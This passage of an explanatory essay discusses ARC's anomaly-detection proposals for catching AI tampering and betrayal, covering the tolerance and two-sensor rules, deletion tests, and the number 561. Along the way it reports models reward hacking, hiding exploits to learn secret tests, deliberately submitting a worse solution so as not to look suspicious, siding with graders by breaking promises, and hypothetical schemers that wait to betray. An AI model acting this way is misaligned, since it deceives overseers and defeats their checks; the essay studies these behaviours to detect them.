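A coding model might have a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. Højmark and colleagues point out that it could do this without reasoning about how people score its work. Such a habit is a separate mechanism, so the tolerance rule can deal with it if it is rare. But a model that works out what will earn a high score and does that may use the same reasoning to skip one test and to write an excellent program for another task.

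### Whether a schemer betrays for its usual reason

ARC hoped the test would also catch schemers like Christiano's paperclip-seeking model, because their decision to be honest stays the same throughout training and changes only during a betrayal.

In a simple version that Xu gave Filan, an AI checks every day whether it has reached day 50. It behaves well until then, and after that it tries to kill everyone. Training covers only the first forty days. Any explanation of why this AI never attacked people in training has to include the fact that the check always came back negative. On day 50 the check comes back positive, so that part of the explanation no longer holds and the test raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do. Christiano's reply to Vikrant Varma, that a sub-explanation can hold the model's decision fixed at "tell the truth", relies on the same idea.

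Filan was not convinced, arguing that someone who learns chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, but at a high enough level of abstraction is reasoning as they always have. The same is true of an AI that has always been waiting until it can take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little more than a year and explains in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he came away sceptical. His essay on anomaly detection argues that a schemer behaves well and later betrays people for the same reason, to gain power. It may even have done small subversive things during training that nobody noticed, so the betrayal need not be entirely new. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to build a training set that is both diverse enough to be useful and free of such behaviour. There might be some way to define mechanisms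 so that a betrayal counts as new without constant false alarms, but Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

Whether small subversions in the reference data defeat the test depends on how common they are. Suppose the model decided to subvert its task in 0.1% of the reference cases, and these cases looked fine. Fixing the decision at "tell the truth" then loses about 0.1% of the pattern. With ε at 0.005, that loss is small enough to accept, and the test still flags a betrayal. If the model subverted its task in 1% of the cases, the loss is too large. Every plausibly good sub-explanation must then allow for both decisions, so the betrayal can pass.

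The point about motive is harder to answer. Christiano's reply works for a model that first decides whether to be honest and then works out the honest answer, because a sub-explanation can fix the decision and leave the rest alone. But a model might compare its possible answers and choose the one that helps it most. If that was always the true answer in training, the model never made a separate decision about honesty that a sub-explanation could fix.

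Whether the test can still catch this model seems to depend on which pattern the test has to explain. An explanation of why the model's answers were accurate has to include the fact that accurate answers always served its purposes, for instance because graders would have caught a lie. This stops being true once the model can lie safely. An explanation of why its answers looked acceptable does not need this fact, because "it gives whatever answer will pass" explains both honest answers and successful lies. Unfortunately, the test needs a pattern that people can recognise in the output, and they cannot recognise accuracy on a new question unless they already know the answer.

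The vault is a more favourable setting because the test can ignore the planner's motives and cover just the path from plan to picture. A planner that wants approval may propose a good lock and a taped lens for the same reason, but an honest predictor still forecasts the two pictures in different ways. The objection therefore applies mainly to models that choose their outputs to serve a goal. A predictor could also do this, like the paperclip-seeking video model in Christiano's post.

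Christiano also described a predictor that has no hidden goal but could fail in much the same way. It tries to forecast what it will see, but it suspects that it is inside a simulation that someone created to influence predictors like it. Its forecasts are reasonable under ordinary conditions, but at a key moment it concludes that its simulators are fairly likely to introduce an error, and it forecasts that error. Christiano expected this to count as an anomaly for the same reasons as a betrayal. Someone who agrees with Matolcsi could answer that the predictor was forecasting its simulators' choices all along, and that this was just the first time they chose something odd.

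A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in June 2026 that much of what ARC now considers central to its agenda came after Matolcsi's critique. The newer work on estimating averages doesn't settle whether a betrayal would count as a new mechanism.

### How clean real training data are

For a current AI system, the obvious source of reference data is its own training or something similar. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automated, scores the results. A high score corresponds to the diamond appearing on camera, and tampering corresponds to reward hacking, where a model gets the score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

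The full paper on the Apollo and OpenAI study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cites Baker and colleagues (2025) and Arx and colleagues (2025) to show that developers commonly observe reward hacking when they train models on coding tasks. It also reviews evidence from 2026, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

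Some of this behaviour seems designed to get past whoever checks the data. In a case Anthropic documented for Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anyone who judged the case by its score would probably have put it in the trusted set.

Reading what a model writes while it thinks helps, but it doesn't catch every case. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the family of models behind OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such an action without openly reasoning about the grader. The rates may be much lower in ordinary training, because the tests were designed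 to bring out this behaviour.

Estimates from actual training exist for newer models, but they mostly measure whether a model is aware of being graded, not whether it cheats. Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, gives figures for coding environments where the grader was especially easy to exploit. About 24% of episodes there showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% were actively exploitative.

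Suppose 6% of a reference set consisted of successful exploits, all of one kind. The owner would need a tolerance of at least 0.06, and the test would flag every honest way of succeeding with a share of 6% or less. At most fifteen honest mechanisms could be common enough to pass, which is very few for something as varied as programming. Leaving out the environments that are easiest to exploit should lower the share of exploits a good deal, but developers would have to know which ones those are.

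### Models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues ran experiments that are more relevant to shared motives. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In ordinary training, this is almost impossible to distinguish from doing what people want, because the grader usually rewards what people want, so they changed what the model believed.

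Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how AI models respond, so the model has no described responses to imitate. The opposition between the two parties is essential because in earlier trials, when the documents covered one party at a time, models tended to attribute the same preference to the others.

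Both copies promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task they could finish only by using it.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it when it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator gave a similar result. The same tendency appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

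The checkpoints came from a capabilities-only run without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The trend in coding style was stronger in some tests than in others. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. Still, the method seems to measure what it should. When Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

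Largely the same process, then, leads the late checkpoint to keep promises and to break them. If the owner gathered reference data where the grader rewards honesty, she would find mostly honest behaviour and could label it correctly, but much of the normal reason for that behaviour would be that honesty is rewarded.

Xu's answer about day 50 may not rescue the test when the model is a reward-seeker. If the model believed throughout the reference data that the grader rewards honesty, a sub-explanation could treat this belief as fixed, and the test could raise an alarm when it changed. But reinforcement learning covers many tasks whose graders reward different things, so a model that follows the grader has to work out what each one rewards. An explanation of its behaviour across all these tasks would need to treat the belief as a variable. "This grader rewards a broken promise" might then look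 like another value of that variable, which would make a reward-seeker harder to catch than a schemer waiting for a particular date.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects that penalising bad behaviour in training could lead to models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty, and he thinks evidence from the last few years has made this more likely. A model with an ambitious long-term goal might look even better, because it would want to be deployed as widely as possible and would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, so its reference data could contain no tampering. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

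### Cleaning the data

Most of the available remedies deal with tampering that labellers missed. Christiano and colleagues collected several in "Avoiding data errors", an appendix to their 2021 report. To train the reporter, they wanted extremely few mistakes in the labels, because mistakes favour the human simulator. If training takes a billion examples and none may be wrong, the error rate has to be around one in a billion. The normal-reason test can tolerate errors as long as their total share stays below ε, a much easier target that the same methods could help to reach.

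One method is to train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong. The person will then often decide they aren't sure, which is acceptable as long as they remain sure in enough cases. Christiano and colleagues thought the critic's task was relatively easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will believe. They did not consider the required level of confidence extraordinary.

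Dropping doubtful cases is also likely to remove honest defences, because a night with a robber in it is more doubtful than a quiet night. In the vault example, suppose that 90% of cases are undisturbed nights, 2% are defences and 8% are tampered, and that after hearing the critic, people keep nine tenths of the undisturbed nights, a quarter of the defences and a hundredth of the tampered cases. Tampering now makes up about 0.1% of what is left, and defences about 0.6%, so a tolerance of 0.003 gives the right verdict on all three. This works because people dropped tampered cases at a much higher rate than defences. Tampering started out four times as common, so for it to end up rarer, people have to keep it less than a quarter as often as they keep defences. If they find the two equally suspicious, even throwing out almost everything doesn't help.

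Another suggestion is to save the most careful checking for the examples that matter most. Christiano and colleagues thought that extreme care over every example might be too expensive. But if a handful of wrong labels is enough to turn a good reporter into a bad one, those examples must have an unusually large influence. Researchers can estimate this with influence functions, which calculate roughly how a model would change if a given example had counted for less in training. They can then discard the most influential examples or label them again. This suits rare mistakes, but if 800 of 10,000 recordings are tampered with in the same way, removing any one of them changes the model very little, so none will stand out.

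Needing less data would also help. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough, and people can examine each example carefully. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on this, partly because some methods that let a reporter learn from fewer examples might favour the wrong reporter.

An automatic detector might do some of the checking. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI, proposes using a model's internal features to detect suspicious training signals, which people can then investigate or discard. Someone still has to supply a first clean set, because the detector needs trusted data to learn what is ordinary.

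That set would probably be small. In their advice on what to do if a powerful AI arrived with little warning, Christiano and colleagues recommended including "a small amount of extremely careful data". How small it can be depends on the tolerance. If people check 300 random cases and all of them are genuine, they can be about 95% confident that tampering causes less than 1% of such cases. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases. With 300, a cautious owner would set the tolerance ε to at least 0.01 and would lose every honest mechanism rarer than that. She could justify a smaller tolerance with other evidence, such as guards, seals on the cameras or a visit to the vault to look at the diamond.

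The same advice was to draw on different sources, including people likely to make different mistakes, and to train many reporters and distrust a plan if any of them reports tampering. A similar approach should work for the normal-reason test. If one reference set included a taped lens by mistake and another included a spliced recording, each set would make one trick look normal, but the owner could run the test with both sets and reject any plan that either run flags. Running both would produce more false alarms, and a trick that had fooled everybody would still pass.

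Careful checking does little about a shared motive, and could make it harder to see. A model whose motive is to please its graders has a strong reason to behave well in the cases that people examine most closely. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised the experiments as tests. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. Christiano and colleagues suggested keeping some of the reporters' training data away from the predictor, so that it would be unsure what the human evaluators could do. Even so, they thought their practical methods would almost certainly fail for large enough models that pursue goals of their own.

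The owner needs data on which the motive would lead to different behaviour from honesty. For the agent that runs to the right, moving the coin is enough. The invented documents serve a similar purpose for a model that follows its grader, but the experimenters had to guess beforehand which motive to look for. More tasks of the usual kind won't help, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader will do well on those too.

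Christiano's current plan relies less on flagging individual cases. In *Returning to ARC*, he hopes to explain mechanistically why a model's predictions are good on its training data, and to use that explanation to predict when they will get worse. If the explanation depended on the model believing that it was in training, people would be warned before the model stopped telling the truth.

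## Honest outcomes that arise in unusual ways

An owner who removes every doubtful recording from her reference data may be left with only quiet nights. These recordings are free of tampering, as the normal-reason test requires, but they also include no robberies. If a clever defence then really saves the diamond from a robber, that defence is absent from the reference data, just as a taped lens would be, so the test may reject both.

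### A defence as new as the tampering

Christiano represented the problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In this graph, an event happens if at least one of its causes does.

- The diamond is safe if nobody tries to steal it, or if someone tries and a clever defence stops them.
- The camera shows an undisturbed diamond if the diamond is safe, or if a robber tampers with the camera.
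- The pressure plate under the diamond gives its usual reading if the diamond is safe, or if a robber tampers with the plate.

Both sensors can therefore look right because there was no theft, because a defence stopped the theft, or because someone tampered with them. Christiano believed that the test could probably tell tampering from a stopped theft. Unfortunately, it may be just as good at telling a stopped theft from a night with no theft. If nobody tried to steal anything in the reference data, "no theft" explains almost the whole pattern. A sub-explanation can then leave out both the defence and the tampering and still explain almost as much, so a forecast that depends on either one scores 0. A smaller tolerance would not help, because the defence explains almost none of the pattern.

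The predictor may model the defence accurately and correctly forecast that it will work. The test still flags the case, because it compares the reasons behind the prediction with those in the reference data, not with what the predictor can do.

Glider guns cause the same problem in the Game of Life. When a gun emits a glider that passes both sensors, a real glider makes them fire 100 steps apart, but the normal reason also requires the glider to have been in the starting grid. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought "anomaly" was an appropriate verdict on such a glider, but not the one the scientists wanted, since they were trying to detect gliders. Adding guns to the reference data may not be possible, because guns might appear only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people who label the data. ARC thought a test that rejected every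 unusual glider could still be useful, but would not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

According to the same post, a successful test should be able to approve a plan that puts a real strawberry on a plate even if the AI has to fight a complicated military campaign to protect the convoy carrying the last surviving strawberry. Far less unusual plans also cause problems. Strawberries normally reach plates partly because people pick them and carry them without squashing them, and this part of the normal reason no longer holds the first time a robot does the picking.

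### Drills, nanobots and new medicines

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubted that the test could catch schemers, also doubted that it could accept honest but unusual outcomes. In one of his examples, nobody uses nanobots in the reference data. A robber then builds a swarm of them to snatch the diamond, and the AI that guards the vault builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's. The diamond drops back into place inside the vault. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that anyone could define "the usual reason" so that it covers this battle but excludes tampering with the cameras.

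Whether the battle case counts as normal depends on what the normal reason has to explain. Forces between the diamond's atoms kept them in the same arrangement throughout, and light from that same diamond reached a working camera. A normal reason made up of only these steps still holds. But if it also has to explain why the diamond is on its pedestal, it fails, because the usual explanation is that nothing moved the diamond.

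Matolcsi and the others at ARC agreed that the test would flag some honest outcomes, but they disagreed about how many. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, one whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drilling machine. The others thought only something more outlandish would cause one. Matolcsi wasn't sure that this was a meaningful disagreement, because no algorithm was close enough to working for anyone to see what it would flag.

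In the interview with Filan, Xu gave a reason to expect fewer alarms. Almost every input to a capable model is new in some respect, but the model can handle it with kinds of reasoning that work in many situations. An AI journalist that has never seen a coup can still look at the pictures from its cameras and describe them as usual. The test should raise an alarm only if the journalist switches to another kind of reasoning, such as making up a story out of loyalty to one side. Filan asked about an AI in command of the army during the same coup, which would have to solve a problem it had never thought about. Xu thought this was a serious difficulty and gave a starker example, in which a meteor is heading for Earth and two AIs do unprecedented things. One takes drastic action to deflect the meteor, while the other uses the distraction to start a rebellion.

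Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, objected that these are not fringe cases, because much of the important work people want from AI means doing things for unusual reasons. A new drug can't cure a cancer "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured that cancer before. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but does not have to *stay* healthy for the normal reason.

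This reply works well for medicine, because the reference data can include many healthy people and their test results. Vaniver accepted that the answer to "is the patient healthy?" might have a normal reason behind it, but doubted that the same was true of designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure that would surround a star and collect its energy. There are no trusted recordings of a working sphere. An owner might still test familiar parts of the outcome, such as whether a meter shows a high reading because power is flowing through it. She would have to judge for herself whether passing those tests means the sphere is safe and works.

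How much false alarms matter also depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to catch an AI that suddenly betrays its operators, flagging everything unfamiliar for people to review may be acceptable. Xu's approved list of mechanisms would be enough for this, but only if the world changed slowly enough for people to keep the list up to date. A sudden event such as a meteor strike could happen before they updated it. Christiano also thought that an AI restricted in this way could still be superhuman at many tasks, with plans that no person could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera through the same mechanism as before. For eliciting latent knowledge in general, though, Christiano considered it absolutely necessary to handle situations unlike the reference data.

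### The latest common cause

Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but to be in the vault for any reason. This requires a way to tell where one part of the causal chain ends and the next begins. A single sensor can't provide this, because "nobody came", "the diamond is safe" and "the camera shows a diamond" are all links in one chain, and the camera's reading gives no reason to pick out the middle one.

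Christiano proposed using a second sensor to distinguish these outcomes from tampering. If you trace the camera image and the pressure-plate reading back through their causes, the most recent cause they share is "the diamond is safe", whether nobody came or a defence stopped the robber. This is not the case when a robber tampers with each sensor. The Alignment Research Center calls this shared cause the latest common cause of the two readings.

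The sensors' agreement shows that such a cause exists. In Xu's example, the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor detects it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would detect it 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time.

The new test still searches for a sub-explanation that fails to account for the new case, but it now considers only those that meet all of these conditions:

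- It accounts for at least 1 − ε of the sensors' agreement on the reference data, where ε is the tolerance.
- It accounts for the camera's reading in the new case.
- It accounts for the plate's reading in the new case.

The test raises an alarm if one of these sub-explanations accounts for each reading but not for their agreement. The conditions about the new case protect an honest defence. A sub-explanation can no longer omit the defence just because the defence is new, since it then couldn't explain why either sensor still detects the diamond.

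Xu hoped that one could explain two sensors' readings without explaining why they agree, and admitted to Filan that this sounds absurd. Anyone who knows that both sensors detect a diamond can deduce that they agree, but the kind of explanation Xu hoped for doesn't force this deduction. Covariance propagation, which estimates a network's behaviour layer by layer, is of this kind because it tracks the average of each quantity separately from the covariance between them. One can therefore keep an effect on each average and drop the effect on the covariance.

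A linear toy model shows how this works. Let D be 1 when the diamond is on its plate and 0 when it is not. Let T be 1 when someone is tampering with both sensors and 0 otherwise. The camera and the plate both read D + T. In the reference data, the diamond is in place on 90% of nights and away for cleaning on the rest, so the variance of D is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody tampers with anything, but the predictor still gives tampering a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so the variance of T is about 0.0001. D and T are independent, which means that the covariance between the sensors is just the sum of the two variances:

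Cov(camera, plate) = Var(D) + Var(T) = 0.09 + 0.0001 = 0.0901

Tampering contributes 0.0001 of this, or about 0.11%. With a tolerance of 0.005, a sub-explanation may drop that contribution. (At exactly 0.001 it could not, because 0.11% is slightly too much.)

One way to drop tampering's contribution without dropping tampering itself is to pretend that each sensor has its own source of tampering. The camera then reads D + T₁ and the plate reads D + T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are as common as T but independent of each other. Each sensor behaves as before, and the covariance falls only from 0.0901 to 0.09. Giving each sensor its own independent diamond variable D instead would reduce the covariance to 0.0001, losing almost 99.9% of the agreement, so the test rules out that change.

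| New night | D | T | Camera | Plate | Must the explanation keep the shared cause? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clever defence stops the robber | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes, because the cause is D | Passes |
| A robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, because the cause is T | Flagged |

On the night of the defence, T is 0, so an explanation can account for either reading only by the diamond being in place, and it must therefore include the defence that kept it there. Every permitted sub-explanation must also keep D as a single cause of both readings. Together, these steps account for the agreement between the readings, so the plan passes even though nobody has seen such a defence before.

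On the night of the tampering, a sub-explanation can account for the camera reading with T₁ and the plate reading with T₂. But it treats T₁ and T₂ as unrelated, so under it, they would occur together about once in 100 million nights, while the predictor gives a rate of once in 10,000. The test raises an alarm because the sub-explanation leaves the agreement between the readings as a coincidence.

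Agreement on a single night is difficult to measure in this model. The table treats agreement as both sensors reading 1, but covariance is the average product of the sensors' deviations from their usual readings, and that product can be misleading for a single night. On the night of the tampering, D is 0.9 below its average, so it contributes 0.81 on its own, while the whole product is only about 0.01. A rule that counted only this contribution would attribute to the diamond about eighty times the observed agreement on a night when it was missing. The excess arises because an empty plate would also make the sensors agree, at zero. A cross term of about −1.8, which belongs to D and T jointly, corrects most of the excess. If a sub-explanation keeps the cross term and drops only T's own contribution, the total is about −0.99 and the alarm sounds, as it should.

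The verdict therefore depends on how the method handles cross terms. This is a small instance of the question the Alignment Research Center left open about correlation on a single example.

Xu's example of a planner shows what the two-sensor rule is supposed to achieve. The first robber ever is on the way, and the AI controls five levers that cost $1 each to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth the other. A planner that searches for the cheapest way to make both sensors look right will flip the last two levers, for $2. If its plan must also pass the two-sensor rule, it has to build the wall, for $3.

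The rule should also accept gliders from a gun. A sub-explanation of why sensor B fired has to include a glider passing A and meeting no debris on the way to B, and it can include the gun as the glider's source. The step from "a glider passes A and meets no debris" to "the sensors fire 100 steps apart" was already necessary to explain the reference data.

The two-sensor proposal has a definite procedure, but people have worked it through only on paper and only for very simple explanations. Nobody can run it on a trained predictor. In 2022 Christiano said that ARC had mostly set it aside until the details of explanations were clearer, and ARC wrote in the glider post that "we're just not sure if it will work". Christiano was more confident that simpler cases were the right place to start than that this strategy would succeed. Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was for all the anomaly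 detection work to fail, but that if any of it succeeded, the method would probably handle unfamiliar situations too.

### One recorder, one culprit

Suppose the camera and the plate send their signals to a single recorder, which combines them into one status, R, and both of the owner's displays show R. Let H be a hack of the recorder, with variance 0.0001, so that R = D + H. Both displays then equal D + H, and the numbers are exactly those of the toy model, but the test now accepts the hack. All the covariance between the displays passes through R, so no permitted sub-explanation can break the link from R to both of them. To account for either display on the night of a hack, a sub-explanation must also include the hack's effect on R. That effect and the link from R to the displays are enough to explain why the displays agree.

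The hack occupies the same place in this graph as the clever defence did in Christiano's. It is a new cause of both readings, acting through a link that can't be left out. A rule that considers only how the links connect and how much of the covariance each one carries can't accept the defence while rejecting the hack. The latest common cause of the two displays is the status of the recorder, so the rule has confirmed a fact about the recorder, not the diamond.

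If the recorder stores the two signals separately, a hacker has to change both, and a sub-explanation can treat the changes as unrelated. An owner can therefore make the test more likely to work by giving each sensor its own recorder and cable. But the test also depends on how the *predictor* represents the sensors. A predictor can easily compress two sensors that almost always agree into one internal variable, which would link their readings in its computation just as a shared recorder would.

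At least in the simplest case, one robber who tampers with both sensors is less of a problem than one recorder. In the toy model, T was already a single decision that switched on both readings. The test could flag it because the decision affected each sensor separately, so a sub-explanation could keep both effects and drop the connection. This supports Xu's answer to Filan that an explanation must include what the AI does to each sensor, not just its goal of getting good readings.

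This answer is weaker if the AI had the same wish throughout the reference data. Its wish is then a common cause of the sensors' agreement on every night, honest or not, and it is harder to explain how the owner knows the reference nights were honest. Xu found this complicated too. One suggestion was to start with a policy, the part of an AI that chooses its actions, whose weights are still random. Such a policy does nothing coherent and certainly can't hack every sensor, so if a diamond stays on camera while the policy is in control, the diamond is there. One could then ask whether diamonds appear on camera for the same reason under the trained policy. Xu thought the problem was simpler for a predictor that only forecasts what will happen and has no wishes about it.

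A fake diamond is a hard case for the two-sensor rule. Once on the plate, the fake produces both the image and the weight, as a real diamond does. If the predictor represents only "a diamond-like object on the plate", the fake passes. If it represents what the object is made of, a sub-explanation can include the robber's choices of an appearance to fool the camera and a weight to fool the plate, and treat those choices as unrelated. The test would then flag the fake. An atom-for-atom replica is likely to pass because its weight and appearance were not chosen separately. The ordinary normal-reason test rejected the replica because of how it came to be there, but the two-sensor rule is designed to ignore how the diamond came to be safe.

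Filan raised a different kind of honest change, in which the AI improves the sensors. It might cure the illnesses of the people who watch the cameras, or help them communicate, and their judgments would then agree for partly new reasons. Xu's baseline was that people would do all the upgrading themselves while the AI only protected them. If the owner adds a sixth camera to her five, the test ignores it by default, because its definition of "safe" refers only to the first five. She can use those five to confirm that new cases are genuine, collect a new reference set that includes the sixth camera, and run the test with that set. This works as long as some trusted sensors stay unchanged. If she replaced all the cameras at once, she might have no way to check the new ones.

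### Tampering that is only half finished

In 2025, Matolcsi described a later proposal that also relies on sensors agreeing, but tests whether they still agree when part of a plan is missing. If an AI tampers with only one of two cameras, the two will contradict each other. If it carries out only half of an honest defence, the robber may get away with the diamond, but both cameras will show the theft. So one could delete some actions from a plan, give it to the predictor, and check whether the forecast is still consistent.

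The difference is easy to see with plans of two actions, on a night when a robber will come.

| Actions kept | Honest plan: lock the door, call the guards | Tampering plan: loop the camera, weight the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both sensors detect the diamond | Both sensors detect the diamond |
| Only the first | The sensors agree, whether or not the lock is enough | The camera shows a diamond, but the plate registers its removal |
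| Only the second | The sensors agree, whether or not the guards arrive in time | The plate is normal, but the camera shows an empty pedestal |
| Neither | Both sensors detect the theft | Both sensors detect the theft |

The complete plans give the same forecast as each other, as do the empty ones, so only the half-finished plans reveal the tampering. Detecting it doesn't require having seen either kind of plan before.

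*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), an experimental study influenced by ARC's work, gives a related reason for optimism. Failed attempts at tampering may leave strong evidence, which an AI that never tries to tamper may never produce. The study also notes that measurements in honest cases agree through a mechanism similar to the one in trusted data, while those in tampered cases agree through a different one. Neither difference helps with a single yes-or-no measurement, because there is no other measurement to contradict it. Christiano helped the researchers turn such ideas into two training methods they could run on real language models, probing for evidence of tampering and exclusion fine-tuning. Neither method requires finding an explanation first.

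Matolcsi thought that deleting parts of a plan was clever and might be useful in some cases, but objected that it had little to do with explanations. Anyone can delete half the sentences of a plan written in English and run the predictor again. If nobody can read the plan, one can still delete pieces at random, or add noise to the model's internal activations and look for signs of deception. Matolcsi considered such experiments very promising, but saw no special role in them for heuristic arguments. ARC hoped that a good explanation would show which parts to delete. As far as Matolcsi knew, nobody had worked out how, and ARC seemed to have added the idea once it realised that the original test would fail in unfamiliar situations. Christiano's two-sensor proposal looks like an early version of the idea, and it involves dropping the link between two readings, which is a way of deleting part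 of an explanation. This suggests that deletion and explanation are more closely connected than Matolcsi allowed.

Another objection is that a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets, more than a billion for 30 actions. Matolcsi was not very worried and expected that some efficient search would work. Simple cases support that view. If tampering takes one action per sensor, and we keep or delete each action at random, the forecast is coherent only when we keep all the actions or none. Half of the random subsets expose the tampering if there are two sensors, and fifteen out of sixteen do if there are five.

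Longer plans need a better search than random subsets of actions. If a robber has to complete twenty steps to reach the control room before touching any of the five sensors, a random subset keeps all twenty only about once in a million tries. In nearly every other case, all five sensors show a theft. Deleting one action at a time would require only 25 forecasts, and the sensors would contradict each other whenever the deleted action was one of the last five. A planner could counter this by carrying out every step twice, so that no single deletion made any difference. The search would then have to delete actions in pairs.

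Tampering through others is a more serious problem. The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Deleting the action "hire them" removes the whole operation, so every camera shows the theft, while keeping it produces a complete and coherent deception. There may be no subset of the AI's own actions that makes the cameras contradict each other, even though the people it hired still have to tamper with each camera separately.

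ARC proposes deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation for the good readings has to cover what the hired people do to each camera, so removing the part about one camera leaves a contradiction. But an explanation might consist only of "the AI hired competent people who want the cameras to show a diamond", which has no separate parts to remove. Even with a detailed explanation, it isn't clear what deletion means. An honest defence works partly because gravity is constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the forecast would remain coherent if someone deleted that fact. He never understood how the deletion was supposed to work, though he acknowledged that he might have missed a better version of the proposal. There is a simple procedure for plans whose actions can be deleted, but only a sketch, with no algorithm, of how to do the same with explanations.

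An enemy who tampers with the sensors creates a false alarm even for plans with separate actions. Suppose a robber intends to take the diamond and loop every camera, and the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. If we delete the actions that protect the diamond and half of the cameras, the robber takes the diamond and loops the unprotected cameras. Those cameras still show a diamond while the protected ones show an empty pedestal, so the test flags the AI even though its full plan protected the diamond.

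The two-sensor rule should do better here, because the diamond is still a single cause of all the readings, and the AI's work on each camera only explains why that camera is functioning. ARC accepts that the deletion method is weak against hostile tampering and has proposed no solution. Matolcsi thought this weakness was somewhat serious, but was more worried that nobody had any idea how to implement the proposal.

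## Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

The tolerance rule and the two-sensor rule both end by checking whether particular mechanisms produced a given forecast. That check is possible only if an algorithm can tell the mechanisms apart in a single case without using far more computation than the predictor. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm always exists.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls this assumption the tractability of discrimination. In the narrow version, people can efficiently find a discriminator, an algorithm that separates plans that keep the diamond safe from plans that tamper with the sensors. ARC was inclined to assume more broadly that people can do this for any two clearly different mechanisms behind the same behaviour, because the only fact about tampering that the normal-reason test uses is that its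 mechanism is clearly different from the normal one. The test also needs this difference to exist in every case of tampering.

The toy predictor has one signal for the diamond and another for the stored picture, so one can easily tell real observations from tampered ones by reading the two signals. The worrying case is a predictor that forecasts both pictures correctly through a computation that contains neither signal. Christiano's best example of what this might look like comes from number theory.

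### The Fermat test and the number 561

The Fermat primality test checks whether a whole number n is prime without looking for its factors. It picks a random number a below n, called the base, and computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Every prime passes for every base, and most other numbers fail by the time one or two bases have been tried.

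The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass for every base. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n passes for every base exactly when it meets two conditions:

- For every prime p that divides n, p − 1 divides n − 1.
- No prime divides n more than once.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, which introduced the example, gives only the first condition, but the second is also necessary. For example, the only prime factor of 9 is 3, and 3 − 1 = 2 divides 9 − 1 = 8, but 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 9.

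A prime meets the first condition because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 has the prime factors 3, 11 and 17, any of which could have made it fail, but it meets the condition because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. For any prime p, a to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, unless a is a multiple of p. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶¹ and a have the same remainder when divided by 3, 11 or 17. The three primes are different, so a⁵⁶¹ and a also have the same remainder when divided by 561.

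There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below one million, compared with 78,498 primes, so someone who took "prime" to mean "passes for every base" would be wrong about once in 1,800 cases. But suppose they ask an AI for a number above 100 that passes and is also a multiple of 17. No prime above 100 is a multiple of 17, so the AI can only succeed with a Carmichael number, and it may well return 561. The problem is obvious here, but if the extra property were more complicated, people might not notice that it is rare among primes and common among other numbers.

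### How a better test exposes 561

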